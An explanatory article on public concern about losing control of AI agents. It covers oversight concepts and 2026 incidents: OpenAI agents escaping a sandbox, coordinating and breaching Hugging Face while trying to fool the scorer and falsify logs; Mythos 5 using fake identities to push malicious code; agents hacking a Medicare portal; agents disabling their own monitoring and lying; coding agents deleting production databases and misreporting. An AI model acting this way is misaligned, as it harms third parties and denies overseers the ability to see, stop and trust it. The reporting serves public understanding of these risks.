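# Public concern about losing control of autonomous AI agents: the evidence from incidents and surveys, and how it is framed

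## What losing control of an AI agent means

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools, such as a web browser, a code terminal or an email account, to pursue a task over many steps with little human input. In 2026 some of these agents broke into other organisations' computers or took steps that their users had never approved, and the fear that people could lose control of them spread from specialists to the general public. How often agents act without adequate oversight, how worried people are about it, and how the way incidents are described affects opinion and policy are separate questions, and evidence on one does little to answer the others. The term "loss of control" is ambiguous, because people use it for both a cancelled gym reservation and the extinction of humanity.

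### An expense claim, step by step

A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent plans, acts, checks the result and adjusts its plan, repeating this loop until it has finished the task or needs a person's input. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to file receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, identifies the amount and vendor, categorizes the expense and submits it through the employer's system. The system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so it pauses and asks whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. The user agrees, and the agent reads the policy and resubmits the claim.

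The agent fills in the form itself, whereas a chatbot could have explained how to do it. A mistake by the agent therefore enters the employer's accounts before anyone has read the completed form.

Where a person can step in depends on more than the model. It also depends on what Anthropic calls the harness (the instructions and limits under which the model runs, such as a rule never to submit anything without confirmation), on the tools the agent can use, and on the files and systems within its reach. For the expense claim, the openings look roughly like this:

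| Step | See | Approve | Stop | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the receipts | The plan, then the transcribed amounts | As part of the plan | At any moment | Easy: nothing outside has changed |
| Submits the claim | The form, if the agent shows it first | Only if the harness demands confirmation | Until the form goes | Only if the expense system lets people withdraw claims |
| Opens the policy file | The agent's request | Yes or no | By refusing | Impossible: nobody can make the agent not have read it |
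| Submits again | The corrected form | As before | As before | As before |

### What oversight consists of

Those four columns make up human oversight: the responsible people can see and understand what an agent does, approve the steps that matter, stop the agent, and undo what it has done, all soon enough to make a difference. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of safety research priorities, covers much the same abilities in more technical terms. Seeing requires "legibility": a supervisor must be able to follow events, and a log that only lets investigators reconstruct them afterwards is not enough. Stopping includes pausing and redirecting, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the switch. The EU's AI Act already requires part of this, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, people must be able to stop such a system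 and override or reverse its output.

Approval looks like the most fragile of the four. Confirming forty steps of an expense claim is tedious, and users who face a stream of prompts start clicking yes without reading. In submissions to the US government, both Anthropic and the search company Perplexity described this "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability. Anthropic's coding product addresses it by showing the user the whole plan at the start. This reduces the number of prompts, but the plan cannot list unexpected problems, such as the hotel cap, which are the ones that require judgement. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so counting only unapproved actions would understate how closely they watch it.

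A case from Australia shows how a person can lose some of the four abilities while keeping others. A man named Andrew asked an agent running on a Claude model to book him into a popular gym class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found a flaw in the booking system and used it to book classes months beyond the normal limit. Andrew was also fourth on the waitlist for another class, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's reply, as reported by the Australian broadcaster ABC. The agent had discovered that the system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and had tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the waitlist. It told Andrew, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already".

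The agent told Andrew what had happened, but too late for him to approve or stop it. The agent had no way to put the other customer back, according to Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026).

### How much control, and for how long?

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies how AI systems might evade control, has tried to put the whole range of meanings on one scale. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, went through 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for anyone to estimate the cost. They then distinguished three degrees:

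- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict* loss of control is permanent and maximally severe. Human extinction is the example.

Stix and colleagues separate deviation from bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold they adapted from an American homeland security assessment. Deviation therefore includes both a lost place on a waitlist and an accident costing a billion dollars. The literature had neglected this category, as even the least damaging of the 12 concrete scenarios came to around $30 billion. Researchers had been studying catastrophes when the public encountered the problem through an incident at a Melbourne gym.

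Official definitions differ in how serious a failure must be to count as loss of control. A 2025 US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review by a large panel of experts, limits the term to cases where systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

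Stix and colleagues discuss a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This is plainly loss of control under the Senate bill, and arguably under the European code. It falls far short of the international report's definition, because people regained control without trouble. Someone who counts incidents and someone who warns of catastrophe can therefore both use the official term correctly while talking about entirely different things.

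In the broad and most useful sense, loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. The loss can last only an hour. In the severe sense, they also cannot regain control at all.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) instead grades the warning signs. At level 1, worrying behaviour has appeared only in research settings. Level 2 allows for isolated incidents in real use, and at level 5 the control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures no longer work. The scale is useful for tracking whether things are getting worse, but it assumes that small incidents are early stages of the same process that ends in disaster, which is one of the main points in dispute.

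Loss of control can also be *passive*. People hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are convenient or competitors are doing the same, until meaningful supervision is no longer practical. This rarely makes headlines because there is no incident, such as a break-in, to report.

The headlines that do appear can refer to almost any point on the scale. Tom's Hardware called Andrew's assistant "rogue" in *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, and other outlets used the same word for the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Survey questions are ambiguous in the same way. If a pollster asks whether people worry about losing control of AI, one respondent may be thinking of deleted files and another of extinction, and both are recorded as "very concerned".

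### Misalignment, misuse, malfunction, carelessness

The scale measures how bad things get. It leaves open why they went wrong, and here four explanations compete.

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recounts a documented case in which a model searched for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored. The model wrote "let's hack" and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems.

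*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. With agents, this can happen without the user's knowledge. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and when the agent reads the inbox, it follows the instruction and forwards the last ten messages to the attacker.

An *ordinary malfunction* can happen without the agent having a wrong goal or anyone intending harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool.

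*Careless deployment* means giving a system more power or less supervision than its job requires. For example, a firm is careless if it lets an agent delete customer records when the agent only needs to read them, even if the agent never deletes any.

The boundary between misalignment and malfunction is unclear. Researchers still do not know what goals, if any, today's models have, so in practice much of the field takes alignment to mean that a system behaves as intended, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute acknowledges. By that standard, the misdirected image is also a failure of alignment. Misalignment is also different from loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that sufficient safety measures might keep an unaligned system under control, while a perfectly aligned one would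 remain controllable. Stix and colleagues are less sure of the second claim, because they think malfunctions could still cause loss of control even if alignment were solved. Both views can be right only if a "perfectly aligned" system is also one that never malfunctions, which is a demanding standard for software.

Real events tend to mix the four. ASD filed the gym case under goal misalignment and unintended behaviour. The OECD incident monitor's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) called it misuse, in AI-generated text that carries a warning against taking it as the OECD's official view. Misuse seems a stretch. Andrew did ask about jumping the queue, but as Android Authority's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) notes, he never asked the agent to remove anyone. The booking software also let any customer cancel any other customer's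 place, and the agent was free to try this on a live system without asking first. Each label places responsibility on a different party, whether the model's developer, the user or the software vendor. The date is also unsettled. The AI Incident Database's *Gym members* page gives 30 April 2026, while most of the public heard of the case in August.

### Why anyone would test with the safeguards down

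Developers try to find such behaviour before customers do by running agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no connection to the internet or other systems. They also rely on safeguards, meaning training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse harmful actions or block those actions.

For some tests, developers deliberately reduce a model's safeguards to find out what it can do without them. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could carry out a cyberattack. If the model refuses, the company learns that the refusal training works, but not whether the model could carry out the attack. It needs to know because some people can get around safeguards. The Singapore AI Safety Institute cites a 2025 study that collected more than 60,000 successful attempts to get around the safeguards of 19 models already on the market. The problem is worse for models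 that anyone can download, because no developer can effectively keep their safeguards in place.

When a model's safeguards are lowered for a test, containment depends mostly on the sandbox. The agents that reached Hugging Face came out of such a test. OpenAI had lowered the models' cybersecurity guardrails, and the agents found a way onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no access to it, according to Tuquero's (2026) PolitiFact article *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. An escape under those conditions is strong evidence of a weakness in the sandbox, but weaker evidence of how the same model would behave as a product with all its safeguards on. Good behaviour in a sandbox is also imperfect evidence, because models can sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently outside it.

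### From specialists to the general news

People worried about losing control of AI long before AI agents existed. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted a machine so intelligent that people would have nothing left to invent, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. For decades this idea interested few people outside computer science and philosophy. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement received wide press coverage, but it addressed only the most extreme outcome, and it did not explain how AI might cause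 extinction or cite any incident.

In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reported that policymakers lacked a general awareness of what loss of control was, and that policy circles often placed it close to science fiction. Six months later, Axios covered the gym booking alongside several far more serious disclosures. On 2 September, the website of the American public broadcaster PBS ran Tuquero's explainer for readers who might not know what an agent is. It covered the gym waitlist, the break-in at Hugging Face and a hypothetical in which military AI agents launch nuclear strikes on their own.

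## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented case of AI agents escaping their developer's control. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox, found a way to communicate with one another and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Nobody had told them to do any of this, and OpenAI did not find out for a week. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small outside team have published accounts that agree on most of the events but differ on the motive.

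### Two months of warnings

According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident began on 8 May, when an agent in a training run was unintentionally given an impossible task. The task involved a spreadsheet and relied on files in Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to get online through an internal service that supplies software packages, one of the few things it could reach, and failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note in the same service asking for a copy. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the service, partly thanks to tips they had read there.

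People at OpenAI noticed parts of this well before anyone understood the whole:

| Date | Who noticed what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | An OpenAI monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
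| 5 July | After agent traffic crashed the package service, OpenAI's responders found that an intruder had administrator access to it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intruder in its production systems | It cut off the intruder's access and went public on 16 July |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool flagged odd use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation, and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

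OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but it does not say which. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly described the same record as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

The alert of 27 June looks like the worst missed opportunity. Responders had correctly identified the evaluation and the message board, but the run continued. Perhaps the alert seemed unremarkable because people expect an agent to hack during a hacking test. Eight days later, what the responders had understood still hadn't reached the people in charge, who treated the problem as a security hole in one service. They closed the hole and restarted the agents.

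### The weekend of the attack

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and let many of them run for days. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

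Much of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used a new message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. Agents also adopted rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions, but in one case an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none, and went ahead.

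On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent discovered a flaw that let it extract private data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of other agents left their own tasks to join in. By that afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI estimates that they went from a single compromised process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for services including Hugging Face's internal messaging.

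About 700 agents took part in the attack, a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, but most of those never came across the message board. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined. The small overall share is therefore little evidence of restraint, since few agents had the opportunity to join.

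In their reasoning logs, many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", one wrote. A few held back. One declined to take part. Another, which had found the exposed credentials and the flaw in Hugging Face's servers, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

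The attack peaked on 11 July. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but could not establish this. Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by locking out the remaining agents.

### An attacker without a name

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion run "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company reconstructed the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. It found no sign that the intruder tampered with its public models and datasets, but it did not know whose agents these were. It suggested that they ran on either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken or a freely downloadable model without safeguards. Either possibility would involve a human attacker, and Hugging Face reported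 the intrusion to the police.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. OpenAI had switched off similar safeguards for the agents that carried out the attack. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. Three days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described a cyberattack of unknown origin that marked a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking.

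By then OpenAI's agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. The company's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents broke out onto an underlying server and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Some of the day's activity came from a different unreleased model, whose agents had found material left behind by the earlier ones. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face about them. They learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, which was part of the same incident OpenAI was investigating.

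OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its role on 21 July. For five days the incident had looked like misuse, with a criminal behind the agents. The acknowledgement recast it as a case of misalignment, to which careless containment had contributed.

Details came out slowly. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more details, while the company called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report without giving a date. Within days Hugging Face had published a long technical timeline. When the software developer Simon Willison linked to it on 28 July, he was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agents had got out (Willison, 2026). A day later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures. OpenAI staff disclosed the message board, and its origins in May,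 in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. OpenAI's technical report and the METR investigation both came out on 26 August.

### Stealing the answers or studying the examiner

The first explanation for the attack was that the agents were cheating on a test and went to Hugging Face for the answers. OpenAI's technical report still largely gives this explanation. It describes the attack as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score, and says the agents were looking for solutions online.

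METR and Redwood Research reached a different conclusion, mainly because of the order of events. Within hours of setting up the message board, and two days before the attack, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they did not need to steal it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for taking a shortcut. They spent most of their collective effort trying to get past that check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

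METR's second line of evidence is weaker. METR had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive they expressed. Information about the scorer, or access to it, came up in 97 cases, and finding solutions or other agents' work came up in 89. When the same system picked one main motive for each agent, it assigned about 60% to the scorer and roughly 30% to solutions or other agents' work. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The older account was therefore incomplete, though it had some basis. The motives also come only from what agents wrote in their chains of thought, the running text that a model produces as it works, which may not be a full record of what drove them.

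The scorer's check did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test looked only at whether the flag was correct, so the agents could have submitted it on 9 July and received full marks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a plainer summary that says more about the scorer than the technical report does, notes that the whole effort did not improve the score.

The difference in motive matters for oversight because an agent that looks up answers spoils one test result, while one that tries to deceive its examiner is trying to stop people from finding out what it did. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents in its transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and that about 7%, or at least 96 agents, managed to falsify entries in it. All the successful cases that METR saw were small and obvious trials, though it could not rule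 out subtler ones. It found no agent that had erased evidence after the fact.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts, unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave to METR. The two reports agree that the agents were almost always trying to deceive the automated scorer. Agents often wrote about getting around automatic security checks, but very rarely about hiding from people.

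### Six days on site

Three people carried out the outside investigation, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work but provided free use of its models, which METR valued at about $400,000.

The investigators' findings changed as OpenAI gave them more transcripts. On their first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete the set was, they picked messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Most of those agents were missing from the set, and OpenAI's own check suggested that it held only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied more transcripts, for a total of about 1,300. When the investigators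 repeated the test, they could link 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the collection. One of their main findings, that agents had successfully falsified records, came only on this third visit, after the two days originally planned.

The investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model was behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The investigators spot-checked what they could and caught errors, including an early chart that left out a large amount of data.

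They also found a more worrying bias. One of the attacking agents had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding label, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that even the first summary might be too harsh because the attacker had received approval on the message board, though that approval came from the other attackers. METR says it cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misled it, though it saw no specific case of this.

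OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. The agreed questions covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the activity in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. They also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether the company responded properly. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. METR also says that it depends on good relations with AI companies, that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and that these concerns affected some of its judgement calls in drafting.

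These terms make the report much stronger on what the agents did than on what OpenAI did, for which the main source is OpenAI itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the company did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. METR provides only an outline of them. The instructions told agents to use the specified weakness and warned that any other route would count as a failure, so the agents had no good reason to think any method was allowed.

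### What carries over to ordinary use

OpenAI did badly on all four of the abilities that make up oversight. It could not see the attack while it was happening, so it had no chance to approve or stop it. Hugging Face reversed much of the damage by rebuilding its compromised machines and replacing its credentials, but the theft of its code could not be undone. This was a loss of control in the broad sense but not in the severe one, because once OpenAI knew what was going on, its staff could and did shut the agents down.

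OpenAI now has AI monitors reading its agents' chains of thought, and says that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, though OpenAI also improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after the event. More importantly, an alert only helps if someone acts on it, and the run continued after a person received one on 27 June. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that staff should pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule addresses that failure more directly than the monitor does.

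The conditions were also far from those of ordinary use. OpenAI's technical report calls the case an outlier, produced by impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led agents astray, though its summary of the same day calls it a "warning shot" for the world. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents attacking ExploitGym tasks were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software setup of its commercial products. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, and it reports the improvement as a ratio without the starting rate, so customers can't tell how often agents would still compromise outside infrastructure.

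There are two reasons to see the case as more than a laboratory accident. First, GPT-5.6 Sol is a public product, and even if its agents played a minor part, one of them repeated the break-in on a second Hugging Face server. Second, the behaviour began before the hacking test, in May, with a spreadsheet and a missing file. Those training runs also lacked the full protections of a commercial product, but broken tasks like these are common outside laboratories, for example when someone forwards a dead link. One incident is not enough to establish how often agents respond by looking for a way around the obstacle. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether this incident belonged to a wider pattern, so the evidence for that has to come from other cases.

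## Other cases, in testing and in everyday use

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic paused all its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Forkast. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into three organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a case on 4 August. OpenAI also searched its old records and found that one of its agents had got into an Australian government website in June. Most of these cases came to light only because someone looked for them weeks or months later.

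### A British test with the internet switched on

AISI's agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran this exercise 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an older one. It gave the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. It did not tell the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

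In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. An agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use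 of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

The maintainer refused the code during the target's own code review, an approval step for which AISI had no equivalent. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

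On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and it stopped every run within about an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the agents as they worked, so the alarm came from general network security. AISI went public a week later, which was prompt by the standards of that summer, after notifying GitHub, which hosts the project's code.

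AISI points out that no agent escaped a sandbox, since the internet access was deliberate. It also says that the test conditions do not reflect how the public gets these models. That is true of most users, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the classifiers built into its generally available counterpart, Fable 5. The model is therefore also used with fewer filters outside testing.

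Impossible tasks were a major cause of the Hugging Face attack, and they partly explain this case too. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without exceeding its scope. In other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly but misbehaved anyway.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts AISI's agents, which were meant to have internet access, with Anthropic's own, which had it by accident. The prompt in Anthropic's evaluations stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. An outside partner, which Forkast names as Irregular, had built the evaluations, and a misconfiguration left the connection open. The usual cyber safeguards were off, and none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

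The consequences were worse than in AISI's case. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. To get the email address it needed for an account there, the agent tried other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, then found a free email provider. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the agent used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

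Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but found a real one with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Four separate runs attacked the real company. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated third-party accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to find a way to abort its task, which suggests that agents also need a way to abort tasks.

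The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic did not catch any of the break-ins until July, when it searched about 141,000 old transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The search missed the January break-in by Opus 4.6 because Anthropic did not know that those runs had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, the evaluator that had investigated OpenAI.

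Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring about serious break-ins, but it doesn't rule out milder ones, and Claude was checking the conduct of other Claude models. METR has since agreed to investigate independently. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks, compared with the six days its team had at OpenAI, and can be extended. It also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

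In its own four cases, Anthropic found no agent that coordinated with others or tried to conceal evidence. AISI's runs included both behaviours and involved one of the same models. The absence of such behaviour in a handful of runs is therefore weak evidence that a model will not engage in it.

At least two more developers had cases of this kind. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 5 August that a Meta model hacked another company during testing. AISI's alignment investigation of Mythos 5, published in October, also refers to an incident involving a Google model.

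### The Medicare portal

Both AISI and Anthropic had told their agents to hack something. The agent that got into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had the much more ordinary task of researching medical spending.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the safeguards of the company's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public medical data from a government health institute, it turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the scheme. Between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, it broke in and retrieved public and non-public data. It was still 18 June in California, which is probably why many accounts give that date.

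OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Reports differ on how many systems were involved. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) says that the model reached four government systems, whereas Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) describes three of the four only as potentially compromised.

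The harm looks modest, and what angered the government was the delay:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after reviewing "billions" of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
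| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and notifies the national cyber security agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other central bodies have been told |
| 24 September | The breach is public |

OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency. Its monitoring failed to detect the breach for up to 55 of those days, and the company then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling the agency. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it had meant to finish investigating before briefing the agencies in full. It now accepts that it should have shared its early findings. Its notice was five paragraphs long, and the government then took nine days to get the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

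AISI wrote in August that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The OpenAI case weakens Anthropic's argument, because the agent behaved this way without being told to conduct one. However, it lacked safeguards that a commercial product would have, and their absence may well explain its behaviour.

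In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. Neither case caused any reported harm to outsiders, but they matter because OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch incidents like the Medicare breach.

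### Agents in customers' hands

Customers who deploy agents have similar problems on a smaller scale, usually with their own data. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without permission, but it deleted the live database anyway. It then falsely told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed, but he restored the data. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, so that a freeze no longer depended on the agent obeying it.

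Nine months later, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database in a similar way. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent running on a Claude model was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete what it took to be test data. That credential was created to manage web addresses but gave far broader access. The deletion took seconds and removed the live database and the backups stored beside it. The hosting company later recovered the data.

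Other customers' agents have harmed third parties. Andrew's gym assistant caused a stranger to lose a place on a waitlist. Another agent, named MJ Rathbun and built with the open-source software OpenClaw, proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Anthropic recounts that after a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal. This happened outside a laboratory, and publishing an insulting article takes no hacking skill that a cyber filter could block.

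### Side by side

The table leaves out cases with too little public detail to compare.

| Case | Task | Harm | Who noticed | Time to disclosure | Oversight that was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | Hacking exercise with open internet | None found | AISI's security team, on the fourth day | A week after detection | Live monitoring, stated limits |
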